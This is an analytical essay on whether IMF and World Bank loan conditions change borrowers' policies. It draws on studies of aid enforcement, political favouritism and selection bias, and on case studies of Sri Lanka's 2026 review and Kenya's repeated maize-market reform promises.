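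Svensson concedes that most of the support for his account is anecdotal or comes from case studies. Sida gives grants and is much smaller than the World Bank, so the Bank may not behave the same way. The explanation fits the IMF even less well. The IMF lends from a standing pool of members' money, and no parliament shrinks that pool because the IMF lent little that year. It earns much of its income from charges on its loans, so it has some incentive to lend, but it has no year-end deadline for doing so.

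### Making countries compete for the money

If managers pay out the money because it has no other use, the donor could create another use for it. Svensson (2003) proposed that instead of promising each country a fixed amount, donors commit a larger sum to a group of countries and divide it afterwards according to their relative performance.

Suppose a lender puts $500 million into a common pool for five countries instead of promising each one $100 million. If four governments reform and the fifth does not, the four might get $125 million each, so paying the fifth would take money away from them. In the game, say this raises the value of the alternative use from 10 to 50. After a breach, the lender now prefers to withhold, since 50 is more than 40, so its threat is credible even though it is as kind as before. After a reform, it still prefers to pay, since 100 is more than the 90 it would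 get by sending the money elsewhere.

Competition would also help the donor to tell bad luck from lack of effort. Suppose two neighbouring countries each promise to cut their budget deficit by 3% of national income. The price of the cotton they both export then collapses, which adds 2 points to both deficits. One country's deficit ends up 1 point lower and the other's 1 point higher. Both governments have missed the target and can blame cotton prices, but by comparing them the donor can see that the first made the full 3-point cut it promised and the second cut only 1 point.

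Svensson answers some objections to the scheme better than others. One is that a finance minister can't plan next year's school budget if the aid depends on what four other governments do. He replies that competition should make aid less uncertain when the same shocks hit every country, because a country would no longer lose aid over a misfortune they all share. That works for two cotton exporters, but would not help much in a group that mixed oil exporters with oil importers. Another objection is that competition would be too hard on recipients. He answers that the donor can choose how much of its aid to distribute this way. It could promise 80% in advance and let countries compete for the rest.

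Governments might also collude. If all five agreed to do nothing, none would outperform the others and they could share the pool. Svensson assumes that they act independently and recommends more research. Collusion seems the less serious worry, since any one of the five could break the agreement and take a larger share. Managers in the aid agency are a bigger obstacle, because they would have to run a scheme that takes away their discretion and forces them to make harder choices.

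Another objection is that reform depends on domestic politics, not aid. Svensson answers that the scheme would still send money to places where it does more good. That may be true, but with this answer Svensson defends competition as a way of choosing recipients and gives up the claim that it would change what they do.

The Samaritan's dilemma also weakens a competition for aid. The country that finishes last may be the poorest, and a donor that has refused it reform money can still send emergency aid when people go hungry. Other donors can also replace the money. The median recipient country had 23 official donors in 2000, according to figures Svensson cites, so losing one donor's competition would matter little to a government that could make up the loss from the other 22.

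### New loans that keep old ones serviced

A lender that has already lent a lot has a selfish reason to keep lending, because the borrower may need new loans to repay the old ones. Economists call this defensive lending. Suppose a government owes the lender 80 this year and can pay only if it gets a new loan of 100. After repaying the old debt, the country keeps just 20. If the lender withholds the 100 to punish a broken condition, it doesn't get its 80 back, and it has to admit that an earlier loan has gone bad.

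Even the competitive scheme could fail if withholding the money triggers a default. In that scheme, the lender gained 50 by withholding after a breach and 40 by paying. A default that costs the lender 30 would reduce its gain from withholding to 20, so it would pay.

In *Policy Selectivity Forgone* (2003), Nancy Birdsall, Stijn Claessens and Ishac Diwan looked for this behaviour in 37 African countries from 1978 to 1998. They asked what determined the net transfer, meaning new loans and grants minus what the country paid back. The quality of a country's policies mattered little. Donors transferred more to countries with large debts, even where policies were poor, and especially when those countries owed much of the money to multilateral lenders such as the World Bank and the IMF. Much of the extra money came from individual donor governments, which were in effect helping African governments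 repay institutions that the donors themselves own.

Donors may instead have been responding to need, since heavily indebted countries also tend to be in deep trouble. This is another case of the Samaritan's dilemma, and it has the same effect on q. The paper argues that debt relief would let donors be selective again, because a creditor with little at stake can refuse more easily. If that is right, a lender's threats are most believable at the start of the relationship and become less so with each new loan.

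### Favours for political friends

The governments that own the IMF and the World Bank sometimes want a borrower's cooperation on foreign policy matters unrelated to its budget. The United States is the largest shareholder in both.

In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), the political scientist Randall Stone tested whether this affects enforcement, using monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. The IMF enforced its conditions less rigorously against countries with influence over rich donors. Stone measured influence by the amount of US aid a country received, its membership of organisations that tie former colonies to Britain or France, and its votes at the United Nations. He thinks IMF staff are often willing to enforce the conditions, but the shareholders stop them.

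Christopher Kilby found a similar pattern at the World Bank in *The Political Economy of Conditionality* (2009), which covers adjustment loans from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. The Bank's payments depended less on how well a country's economy was managed when that country voted at the UN with the United States, the Bank's main shareholder. Kilby could test this without knowing which conditions each government had met.

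In both studies, the countries friendly with Washington may also have been better risks for other reasons. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland address this problem by studying elected members of the UN Security Council. These members hold ten of the fifteen seats, serve for two years and cannot immediately stand again. Their votes are briefly valuable to the great powers, and the timing of their terms has little to do with their economies. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), which covers up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, they found that Council members received about 30% fewer conditions than other borrowers. In earlier work on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, they found that members also received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans.

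Setting fewer conditions for a favoured government is different from enforcing them less strictly. It lowers C, because the government has less to do, but does not change q. The government may then comply fully and still have changed very little. Most of the evidence on favouritism is about lenders asking for less. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, reviewed 21 recent academic studies and the IMF's own research, and concluded that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get IMF loans with less stringent conditions.

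The largest study of enforcement finds no favouritism. In *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis examined 763 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2015 and found that neither Security Council membership nor voting with the United States or the G7 predicted whether the IMF would interrupt a programme. They suggest that politics may affect the design of programmes more than their implementation.

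This doesn't refute Stone. His sample covers only African countries in a single decade, and interruptions can be handled differently between countries that are equally likely to have one. The estimate for Council members also points towards fewer interruptions, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. There is therefore good evidence that political favouritism affects the terms of loans, but weaker evidence that it affects what happens after a breach. At the IMF, at least, politics is probably not the main reason q is low across so many borrowers, most of which have no special political ties.

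### When another lender is waiting

A rival lender reduces what withholding can achieve, because B is how much more the loan is worth to the government than its best alternative. A rival can also make the original lender less willing to withhold. A lender that expects a rival to take its place knows that withholding will lose it influence without producing reform.

During the Cold War, a Western donor that cut off an African government risked pushing it towards the Soviet Union. Thad Dunning argued in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) that threats to withdraw aid were therefore not credible until the Soviet Union stopped competing for influence there. Earlier research had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. Dunning split that period in the late 1980s and detected the effect only in the later years, after the competition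 had ended.

Around 1990, Soviet support for several African governments also ended and protest movements spread from one country to the next, so the split may reflect more than the donors' credibility. Dunning studied democracy, and rulers may resist democratic reform more strongly than a change in the exchange rate. Still, the timing matches what the theory predicts, and it is hard to see why aid itself would have started to work better then.

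China is the more recent rival. In *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), Diego Hernandez used data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid went with about 15% fewer conditions on World Bank loans. A lender that wants to keep borrowers who can get money elsewhere has to demand less of them.

Hernandez counted conditions, so his result doesn't show whether the Bank also became more forgiving when governments broke them. Nor does it show that African governments reformed less, since dropping conditions that a government was never going to meet doesn't reduce reform.

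The IMF faces less competition, because its borrowers come to it when few others will lend. Reinsberg and colleagues describe a growing "safety net" of regional funds and currency swaps between central banks. But the sums are limited, and some of the money is available only to countries that already have an IMF programme. An interruption to the programme can then cut off this other money too, so B is larger than the IMF loan alone.

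### What a broken programme still costs

Governments plainly fear reviews, because lenders do sometimes withhold money. Of the 763 programmes that Reinsberg and colleagues studied, the IMF interrupted 512, and 291 of those never resumed. The share is higher than in their earlier count, partly because the coding changed. By either count, a government that falls well short of an IMF programme's conditions runs a real risk of losing the money.

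They also asked whether private investors punish an interruption. Their main measure was the credit rating published by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which scored countries from 0 to 100. They compared a country's rating at the start of a programme with its rating at the end, or in the year the programme broke down. After a permanent interruption, the rating was on average 1.77 points lower than it would otherwise have been, about 27% of a standard deviation. Temporary interruptions had no significant effect.

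In monthly data for 30 emerging economies, bond spreads (the extra interest a government pays compared with the United States) rose in the month after a review became overdue. The result is only weakly significant, and in a separate analysis of permanent interruptions, the increase was short-lived.

This is evidence of a modest penalty. A fall of less than two points on a 100-point scale is unlikely to persuade a government to adopt a reform that it thinks would lose it the next election. The interruption may not have caused all of the fall, since a country with a worsening economy tends to both abandon its programme and lose investors, but the result held when the researchers controlled for growth, inflation and the quality of institutions. Two older studies that they summarise disagree. One found that portfolio investment declined after suspensions in 106 developing countries between 1979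 and 1995. The other found no significant effect on capital flows, but its measure of suspensions, based on the share of the loan drawn, was noisy.

The market penalty also varies by country. A government that sells bonds abroad every year will notice a higher spread. Many of the IMF's poorest borrowers hardly use those markets, so they mainly lose the IMF's own money and whatever other official lenders hold back.

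Even when a loan is "permanently" interrupted, the loss may not last. The average borrower in the study had six IMF programmes over 35 years, and Kenya, Mauritania, Malawi and Senegal had 13 each. Only 10% of programmes went to first-time borrowers. Reinsberg and colleagues call this a dependency trap, in which an interruption frightens investors, borrowing gets harder, and the country has to return to the IMF. A government that breaks a condition therefore risks a delay more than exclusion, because it can expect to negotiate another programme.

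The researchers recommend that the IMF be more accommodating, so that temporary interruptions don't become permanent. That would spare some harm to borrowers that can't comply. It would also lower q, because governments that are unwilling to comply would have even less to fear from missing a review.

### Sri Lanka's seventh review

The IMF has continued to lend to Sri Lanka despite missed targets. It approved the current loan, worth about $3 billion over 48 months, in March 2023, after the country had defaulted on its foreign debt. On 2 December 2026 the Board completed the seventh review and released about $340 million. The government had missed eight targets, according to Daily FT's *$ 2.5 m Treasury fraud, vehicle duty surcharge, fuel subsidies and reserves* (2026). Five of these were among 17 deadlines for structural reforms, which did not need waivers. The other three were binding, and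 IANS's *IMF board unlocks $340 million for Sri Lanka after seventh review* (2026) confirms that the Board waived all three.

The most prominent miss was on net international reserves, which are the central bank's foreign reserves minus its short-term foreign currency debts. The floor for the end of June was minus $556 million, and the actual figure was minus $610 million. According to Daily FT, the central bank fell short because it sold dollars to steady the market during the war in the Middle East, moved some reserves into gold, and bought fewer dollars than planned as importers had brought their orders forward. In a letter of 13 November, the president and the central bank governor asked for a waiver, pointing out that the bank had bought $992 million in the third quarter and met the September target.

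The Board's decision is hard to fault. The reserves shortfall was $54 million, and the government had already corrected it. Withholding $340 million as a penalty would have left the country with fewer reserves in the middle of an oil shock.

The second waiver concerned a debt payment of $2.5 million to Australia's export credit agency. Hackers had diverted the money with fraudulent emails, which left Sri Lanka in arrears. The IMF had already waived this breach in May because it was minor and the government had tightened its payment procedures, according to Daily FT's *IMF cuts Sri Lanka growth forecast to 3%, allows temporary fiscal easing*. By December the government had still not paid, and it now promises to do so by the end of January 2027. The delay suggests that the first waiver put little pressure on the government to pay.

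The third breach is the most informative about q, because the government chose it. The programme forbids new or tighter import restrictions for balance of payments purposes, and the government had extended a surcharge on vehicle duty. The IMF had also found that Sri Lanka had broken this rule at the previous review in May, and the Board still paid. In December the Board paid again, this time with a promise that the government would scrap the surcharge by the end of the month.

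The IMF did get some of what it asked for. It had made the 2027 budget a prior action, and the government met that condition before the Board's decision, as the deputy finance minister noted in Daily FT's *Govt. says IMF review shows economy stable* (2026). Tax revenue was also far above the programme's floor. The Board could reasonably think that a government keeping its largest promises deserved some patience with the smaller ones. Xinhua's *IMF approves 340 mln USD disbursement to Sri Lanka* (2026) reports that the Fund called performance "broadly satisfactory" but acknowledged that structural reform had slowed.

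Cyclone Ditwah hit Sri Lanka on 28 November 2025, when the fifth review of its IMF loan was nearly complete. The IMF postponed the review to assess the damage and meanwhile lent $206 million from a separate emergency facility (IMF 2025). The government had done nothing to deserve a penalty, and few people would want a lender to withhold emergency help. But every borrower can see that the IMF lends after a disaster even while a review is on hold.

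With $2.7 billion of the $3 billion now paid, the Board has about $300 million left to withhold if the surcharge is still in place at the next review.

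## How politics inside the borrowing country decides reform

Even a lender that always withheld the money after a breach could not secure a reform if the government would lose more from the reform than it would gain from the loan. In the test q × B ≥ C, C is the loss to the people in power, which can be very different from the loss to the country.

In Kenya's maize trade, for example, a state monopoly called the National Cereals and Produce Board bought the country's staple food at a fixed price. In *Aid and Reform in Africa*, a World Bank case study of Kenya, O'Brien and Ryan (1999) describe how the board paid large farmers promptly to keep their political support. Small farmers might wait months for their money, pay a bribe or sell cheaply to a bigger neighbour. By 1987 the board's accumulated debts had reached 5% of GDP. Small farmers and taxpayers together had plenty to gain from a free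 market, but there were millions of them, so each would have gained only a little. The large farmers and the board's staff had more to lose, and they could make trouble for the president.

Whether a government reforms also depends on how secure it is in office. Collier (2001), in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, calls the economic costs of adjustment "largely mythical". Collier, who then ran the World Bank's research group, thought that most sensible reforms improve the economy quickly and that governments exaggerated the difficulties to get more aid in return. Even if he is right, a cabinet that expects to fall within six months will face the protests while its successor gets the credit. The lender cannot observe C, so it has trouble telling whether a government faces real political danger or is exaggerating it to bargain.

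C also depends on what leaders want. A president who already believes in free trade may need no payment to cut tariffs, while one who profits from import licences may need a very large one.

### Which governments carried out their reforms

In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, Dollar and Svensson (2000) tried to measure how much domestic politics matters to reform. They began with 272 World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and found nearly all the data they needed for 182. To measure success, they used the ratings of the Bank's Operations Evaluation Department, which sends people to the country after a loan closes to judge whether the reform happened. The evaluators rated 65 of the 182 loans (36%) as failures.

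| | Successful loans (117) | Failed loans (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Ethnic fractionalisation index | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Leader's years in power before the reform | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Staff weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
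| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |

The fractionalisation index is the probability that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic or language groups. The failed loans were about as large as the successful ones and had almost the same number of conditions. The two groups differed mainly in the borrower's politics and in how much time World Bank staff spent on supervision.

Dollar and Svensson then estimated how each factor changed the probability of success. A model with only political factors, fitted to a slightly larger sample of 220 loans, classified 75% of the outcomes correctly. With other factors at their average, a newly elected government had about a 95% chance of success, and an unelected leader who had been in power for 13 years had about 65%. Loans to poor countries and to Africa failed more often, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for politics.

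The 75% accuracy is only about 11 percentage points better than predicting success every time, which would have been right about 64% of the time. Dollar and Svensson's predictions also rely partly on government crises during the programme, which a lender could not have known about when deciding whether to approve the loan. Some of those crises may even have resulted from the failed reform, as when a government doubles the price of bread and the cabinet collapses.

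The model's treatment of ethnic division and time in power is also rather odd. Dollar and Svensson let both effects change direction at some point because that form fitted the data best. The chance of success peaks at an ethnic fractionalisation of 0.44 to 0.49, so a country with no ethnic divisions scores about as badly as one near 0.9. The chance falls over a leader's first 15 to 21 years in power and then rises. On that curve, 30 years in power are no worse than 12. Yet Dollar and Svensson write that their model predicted failure for the reforms President Suharto of Indonesia began in 1997, partly because he had ruled for more than 30 years.

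The findings on elections and instability are more convincing. They are simpler, and they held up in every version of the model.

### Why more supervision did not go with more success

Failed loans took up almost 50% more supervision time than successful ones, probably because managers send extra staff when a loan is already in trouble. Simply comparing the two groups therefore cannot show whether the extra supervision helps.

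Dollar and Svensson dealt with this by estimating the effect in two stages. They first predicted how much staff time each loan would get, using characteristics that they argued did not themselves affect success, including the loan's size, the number of conditions, and the country's population, income and region. The Bank spends more time on small countries than on large ones, for instance. They then tested whether loans that got more staff time for these reasons were more likely to succeed. If supervision works, a small country's loan should succeed more often than a large country's when their politics are similar.

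In the simple model, more preparation time was associated with success and more supervision time with failure. Both links were statistically significant, but neither was in the two-stage model. Dollar and Svensson concluded that the links came from how the Bank allocates its staff, with more preparation for programs likely to succeed and more supervision for failing ones. They found no sign that either kind of work changed the outcome.

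But the two-stage method is much less precise. It roughly tripled the margin of error for both kinds of staff time, so the results are compatible with supervision having no effect or helping a good deal. The paper failed to find an effect of donor effort, though people often wrongly remember it as showing that there is none.

The method also fails if any of the characteristics in the first stage affects success directly. The number of conditions is the obvious candidate, since Reinsberg and colleagues later found that IMF programmes with more conditions were more likely to collapse. If the same is true at the World Bank, loans with many conditions got more staff time but also had worse prospects, and the method would wrongly count their failures as evidence against the value of staff time. Dollar and Svensson found no relationship between the number of conditions and success in their own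 data, but the effect at the IMF was small, and a sample of 182 loans could easily be too small to detect it.

Their measure of success is also open to question. The evaluators worked for the World Bank, though their department reported to the board rather than to the managers who had made the loans. They might have favoured elected governments, but Dollar and Svensson doubt it, because World Bank publications of the period often praised Chile under Pinochet and China. The ratings also agree to some extent with the economic data: three years after the programme, inflation had fallen by about 33 percentage points more in the cases rated successes than in those rated failures. A bigger problem is that the evaluators also considered whether the reform was well designed, so a government that faithfully carried out a bad plan could count as a failure.

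A loan supported every reform in the sample, so the comparison cannot show whether lending leads to reform. Dollar and Svensson say this explicitly, but Collier cites their paper to support the claim that aid has not sped up policy change. The paper's evidence is about what happens once a loan is in place, when the borrower's politics made a visible difference but the Bank's extra effort did not.

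### Does the same hold for the IMF?

*What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues, 2003) came to much the same conclusion about the Fund. It measured implementation by interruptions, compliance with conditions and the share of the money paid out, so its result does not rest on an evaluator's opinion. How far governments carried out their programmes depended mainly on domestic politics. Powerful special interests, political instability, weak bureaucracies and ethnic divisions all made implementation less likely.

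More ethnically divided countries also complied less with IMF programmes between 1992 and 2014. Where the fractionalisation index was one standard deviation higher, the share of conditions governments carried out was about 8 percentage points lower. The gap was about 14 points for binding conditions, and there was no clear gap for non-binding ones. A plausible explanation is that binding conditions tend to include the most painful measures, which people accept less readily if they suspect another group will escape them. Nobody has tested this directly. The IMF pattern also fits poorly with the curve in the World Bank data, where very homogeneous countries did badly too.

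The largest study of IMF interruptions, by Reinsberg and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of domestic politics in its main models, perhaps because the IMF sets easier terms where it expects opposition. Politics may also have more influence on whether a reform takes hold than on whether a review happens on time, since a government can often satisfy a review without doing much.

### Four loans for one maize market

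A government can accept the loan even if C is high. It can then carry out only the easy part of the reform, reverse the reform once the money has arrived, or promise it again in return for the next loan. Kenya did all three with its maize reforms.

Since the Second World War, seven commissions of inquiry had recommended a smaller role for the state in Kenya's grain trade, and freeing the trade was official government policy from 1979. Meilink's *Maize Marketing in Kenya, 1976-1996* traces the lenders' interest in reform to the controls' rising cost to the budget. After failing to change the system through farm projects in the 1970s, the World Bank made maize reform part of four adjustment loans.

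| Year of loan | What the government promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | To liberalise the grain trade | Little progress |
| 1982 | To review maize marketing and act on the review | The Bank held back a tranche for nine months, then paid. The government complied to the letter and later restored the controls |
| 1986 | To restructure the cereals board | The government did not do it |
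| 1991 | To let traders move more and more maize between districts | The government started, stopped, started again and then gave up. The Bank cancelled the second tranche |

The 1982 condition was weak because a government can hold a review without changing anything. When nothing had happened by the due date, the Bank delayed a $50 million tranche, but released it in early 1984 on an assurance that the government would keep its promise. The World Bank admits in its evaluation of its aid to Kenya that it paid when the government had met conditions "in letter but not in spirit". Meanwhile, other donors were paying for the cereals board to expand, and its staff tripled between 1980 and 1987.

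The 1991 loan was designed more carefully. Traders would first be free to move 44 bags, one lorry load, without a permit, then 88, and so on. The ministry announced the first step in April 1991, but in July the cereals board, which stood to lose its monopoly, revoked it. The government resumed the plan early in 1992, but in November the president cancelled it by decree, citing the drought. The drought was real, but the decree also came a month before Kenya's first genuine multi-party election, when the president had the most to lose by upsetting large farmers.

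By then the World Bank had little left to threaten Kenya with. Donors had frozen most of their budget support in November 1991 over corruption, political repression and slow reform, and the freeze covered this loan's second tranche. Freeing the maize trade would probably not have been enough to unfreeze the money. So q for that condition may have been close to zero, even though the donors were unusually tough.

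Collier made the case famous by writing in 1997 that Kenya had sold the Bank the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years, and had reversed it each time after receiving the money. In the 2001 paper the number is five. O'Brien and Ryan's loan-by-loan account supports the count of four, but only the 1982 loan clearly fits the claim that Kenya took the money and then reversed the reform. The government never carried out the 1980 and 1986 promises, so it had nothing to reverse, and in 1992 it lost part of the money. Each loan also covered many other policies, so the Bank was not paying the whole sum for maize reform. Still, Kenya did repeatedly make the same promise, and the Bank kept accepting it.

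O'Brien and Ryan are not neutral either, since Ryan was economic secretary to Kenya's Treasury in the mid-1990s and appears in their account as one of the reformers. On maize, though, they criticise the government as well as the Bank.

### The reforms Kenya did make

Over the same period Kenya abolished all its price controls and ended up with one of the most liberal foreign exchange systems in the developing world. In some areas it went further than its lenders had asked. It began to relax its exchange controls in late 1991 and 1992, when relations with donors were at their worst.

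These reforms had a lower C, largely because fewer people could stop them. The Finance Ministry and the central bank could free prices or the exchange rate by decree. A small group of officials gradually took goods off the controlled list, usually through the annual budget speech, and by 1994 none were left. O'Brien and Ryan write that Kenyan reformers often worked by "stealth", so that the losers had no time to organise. Stealth does not work for a reform that other departments must run for years. Maize reform needed the cooperation of the agricultural ministries, the cereals board and finally the president, and each could block it.

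The government carried out some reforms only in part. In 1991 it announced that it would sell 207 of its 240 state-owned companies. It sold a fair number, but mainly smaller firms and joint ventures whose private partners had first claim on the shares. The railway, the port and the power company proved much harder to change. A civil service programme retired about 50,000 low-paid workers between 1993 and 1998, but the government hired so many teachers that the total public payroll hardly shrank. Both programmes made some progress that lenders could count, but the government mostly avoided the parts that would have lost it the most support.

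Crisis also changed what the government was willing to do. In the second quarter of 1993 inflation reached an annual rate of 101%, and by mid-year Kenya was about $750 million behind on its foreign debts. The big liberalisation of trade and foreign exchange followed. O'Brien and Ryan call the reforms that went beyond the lenders' demands "home grown", but the aid freeze had helped to cause the shortage of foreign exchange, so the donors deserve some of the credit or blame. Still, the main reforms came a year and a half after the freeze, which is a long delay if the government was responding to the loss of money.

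The freeze may have had a faster effect on politics. Kenya legalised opposition parties in December 1991, about two weeks after the donors' decision. Brown writes in *Authoritarian leaders and multiparty elections in Africa* that the donors' conditions forced President Daniel arap Moi to do it. O'Brien and Ryan think that protest at home probably contributed. The concession did Moi little harm. The opposition split, largely along ethnic lines, and he won re-election a year later with 37% of the vote. Brown argues that the donors helped to keep him in power afterwards.

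### How a loan can make reform less urgent

A government that is running out of money has a strong reason to close a loss-making company. If a loan covers the losses for another year, the government gains less from closing the company now, so C goes up. The loan's money can therefore discourage the same reform that its conditions encourage. Collier thinks the discouragement is usually stronger in countries with poor policies.

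Kenya's civil service grew from 160,000 people in 1979 to 277,600 in 1989, while the country received large amounts of budget support. O'Brien and Ryan think the aid probably helped the government put off reforming the civil service and state companies until the 1990s. The World Bank's evaluation raises the same possibility, but it also concludes that some of Kenya's other reforms would probably not have happened without steady lending.

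*Aid and reform in Africa* (Devarajan, Dollar and Holmgren, 2001) compared ten African countries and found that a crisis usually set off reform and aid almost never did. In some cases aid gave bad governments "breathing room". The study is not independent support for the other World Bank research, since Kenya is one of the ten cases and Collier relies on the same project. Because donors often lend in a crisis, it can also be hard to tell whether the crisis or the loan led a government to reform.

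### When conditions help reformers

People in the Kenyan government wanted different things, which C doesn't capture because it is a single cost to the whole government. After the World Bank's failures of the 1970s, Treasury officials such as Harris Mule encouraged it to try again on maize. They wanted the reform but lacked the power to push it through. A loan condition can help people in that position, because a colleague who blocks the reform also puts the loan at risk.

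The political scientist James Vreeland argued in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003) that some leaders seek out loan conditions to help them overcome domestic opposition to reform. Uruguay went to the IMF in 1990 although its foreign reserves were strong. In Vreeland's account, the president wanted the agreement to put pressure on domestic opponents of budget cuts.

This kind of help lowers C. Say a president values the end of a fuel subsidy at 20 but has to give up 50 in favours to get it through the cabinet, so C is 30. If the loan is worth 100 to the president, the reform goes ahead only if q is at least 0.3. Now suppose the ministers would also lose 75 if the loan were lost, because it funds things their departments want. At q = 0.2, their expected loss from blocking the reform is 15, so they settle for favours worth 35, and C falls to 15. The president's own expected loss from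 breaking the condition is 20, so the reform goes ahead. With the ministers' stake included, a q of about 0.17 is enough.

If ministers think the lender will pay regardless, they have no reason to demand less in return for supporting reform. A weak threat therefore fails with the cabinet as well as the president. Ministers must also stand to lose something if the lender withholds the money. O'Brien and Ryan report that in Kenya, ministers outside the economic departments seldom saw any of the budget support in their own budgets. That may be one reason the Treasury's reformers found so few allies. And if the president objects, as with maize in November 1992, a loan condition does little to help a finance minister.

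Conditions seem to help most when a reform has already started. Devarajan and colleagues found that in Ghana and Uganda, aid helped build support for reform inside the government once it was under way. They also found that conditions worked much better when the two sides negotiated them than when donors imposed them. Collier adds that a government can use two or three conditions of its own choosing, but not a list of forty, to show its officials which changes it really means to make. He thinks conditions are of no use for later reforms, such as better schools or courts, because these depend on thousands of people who will never notice whether a tranche arrives.

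Leaders can also blame the lender for unpopular reforms. If voters believe that the IMF insisted on higher fuel prices, the president may lose less support, which lowers C without changing q or B. This can backfire, because the opposition can attack the president for taking orders from Washington. It can also make investors doubt that a reform will last once the loan has been paid. Collier complains that donors claimed the credit for successful reforms, so even governments that believed in the reforms had trouble convincing anyone that they did. When donors criticised political rights in one African country, its head of state threatened to reverse the economic reforms. Collier points out that this threat only made sense if both sides thought the reforms belonged to the donors.

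## Whether conditional loans change policy that would not have changed anyway

Kenya freed its foreign exchange market, as its lenders wanted, while it was running out of foreign currency. A government in that position might well have done the same without a loan, so the reform may not have been a success for the lenders. Researchers can't observe what Kenya would have done without the loan, so they have to estimate it.

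Comparing borrowers with other countries doesn't show whether the loans changed policy, because the two groups differ before any loan is made. Economists call this the selection problem. Governments usually go to the IMF in a crisis, when the old policy has become unaffordable and has to change somehow. Among governments in crisis, those that already want to reform may also be more willing to apply.

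### Sixty reforms, ten of them additional

Suppose 100 governments borrow on the condition that they cut fuel subsidies, and 60 of them do. The compliance rate is 60%, but the effect of the loans depends on how many of the 100 would have cut subsidies anyway. Estimates of that number vary widely depending on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Share that cut subsidies without a loan | Apparent effect of the loans |
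|---|---|---|
| None (assume that nobody would have reformed) | 0% | 60 points |
| All countries that did not borrow | 20% | 40 points |
| Countries in an equally bad crisis that did not borrow | 35% | 25 points |
| The same 100 governments without loans | 50% | 10 points |

The last row gives the true effect and is the only one researchers cannot fill in from data. Moving from the second row to the third removes the effect of the crisis, and moving to the fourth removes the effect of the borrowers' greater willingness to reform.

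In this example the lender paid for 60 reforms, ten of which would not have happened otherwise. For the other 50 governments, C was zero or negative.

Loans can have a large effect even when compliance is low. Suppose 100 governments take loans that require them to sell a state-owned port. If 30 sell, but only five would have sold without a loan, the loans raised the share that sold by 25 percentage points. Selection can also make loans look less effective than they are. If a lender keeps returning to the governments that find reform hardest, its borrowers will have worse policies than other countries even if every loan helped a little.

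### Countries that borrowed again and again

In *What did structural adjustment adjust?* (2004), Easterly, an economist at New York University, compares this last problem to judging a hospital by the health of its patients. The patients are sicker than people on the street, but the hospital did not make them sick. Easterly also points out that many countries borrowed repeatedly. If a patient keeps returning for the same treatment, either the treatment isn't working or the illness needs several doses, in which case the patient should at least get better along the way.

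Between 1980 and 1999, the 20 countries with the most adjustment loans from the IMF and the World Bank received an average of 19 each, compared with seven for all developing countries. Argentina had 30, and Ghana and Ivory Coast had 26 each. Income per person grew by 0.1% a year in the 20 countries and by 0.3% in the developing world. Their budget deficits and inflation were not significantly different from other countries'. Zambia received 18 loans during the period, while its income per person shrank by 2.1% a year and inflation averaged 58%.

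Zambia might have done even worse without the loans, so these averages do not prove that the loans failed. But a defender of the loans has to assume a lot about what would have happened without them. In 1992 the World Bank estimated that adjustment lending had raised growth in middle-income countries by four percentage points. Mexico's income per person grew by 0.4% a year during its 20 loans. If the estimate was true of Mexico, its income per person would have fallen by 3.6% a year without the loans. Bad luck with export prices does not explain the record well. Prices moved against the 20 countries by about 0.5% a year, the same as for developing countries generally, and Uganda grew quite fast although its prices fell almost as quickly as Zambia's.

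Easterly next tested whether policy improved as loans accumulated. He counted a country as severely distorted in a given year if it had any of four problems: inflation above 40%, a black market premium (the extra people pay for dollars on the street) above 40%, a currency overvalued by more than 40%, or interest rates more than 5% below inflation. About half of the borrowing countries were severely distorted, whether they had received a few loans or more than a dozen.

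In his statistical model, an extra loan has an effect close to zero on the chance of severe distortion once the model allows for a general trend. Policies were improving across the developing world in these decades, and the model estimates that the chance fell by about 2.8 percentage points a year regardless of lending. Without the trend, each extra loan appears to lower the chance by 1.4 points.

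The results for individual policies are more mixed. The next table shows how the chance of an extreme imbalance changed with each additional loan or year under an IMF programme, after allowing for the trend. For the budget and the current account, "extreme" means a deficit above 5% of GDP.

| Extreme imbalance | Per extra loan (percentage points) | Per extra year under an IMF programme (percentage points) |
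|---|---|---|
| Black market premium | −1.5 | −2.6* |
| Very negative real interest rate | −0.8 | −2.1* |
| Inflation | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Overvalued currency | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Budget deficit | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Current account deficit | −0.1 | +1.3 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The two clear gains are in policies that a central bank or finance ministry can change quickly. A black market in dollars disappears when the government lets the official exchange rate move, much as happened in Kenya. But a government can also devalue an overvalued currency by decree, and the loans had no clear effect on overvaluation. Easterly did not test slower reforms such as privatisation, better tax collection or a smaller civil service, but he notes that the World Bank and the IMF complained of even less progress on those.

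The overall result does not prove that the loans had no effect, for two reasons. First, the model includes only countries with at least one loan, so it measures the effect of additional loans and could miss a country that needed just one or two. Second, the estimate is imprecise. With the trend included, the data are compatible with each extra loan lowering the chance of severe distortion by almost 2 percentage points or raising it by slightly more than that. Over ten loans, a reduction of that size per loan would be a substantial improvement.

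Easterly addressed selection more directly by using instrumental variables, including votes at the United Nations, past colonial ties, US military aid and population, to predict how many loans each of 117 countries would receive. Countries with more predicted loans did not improve their policies more, and the effect on growth was tiny and statistically insignificant.

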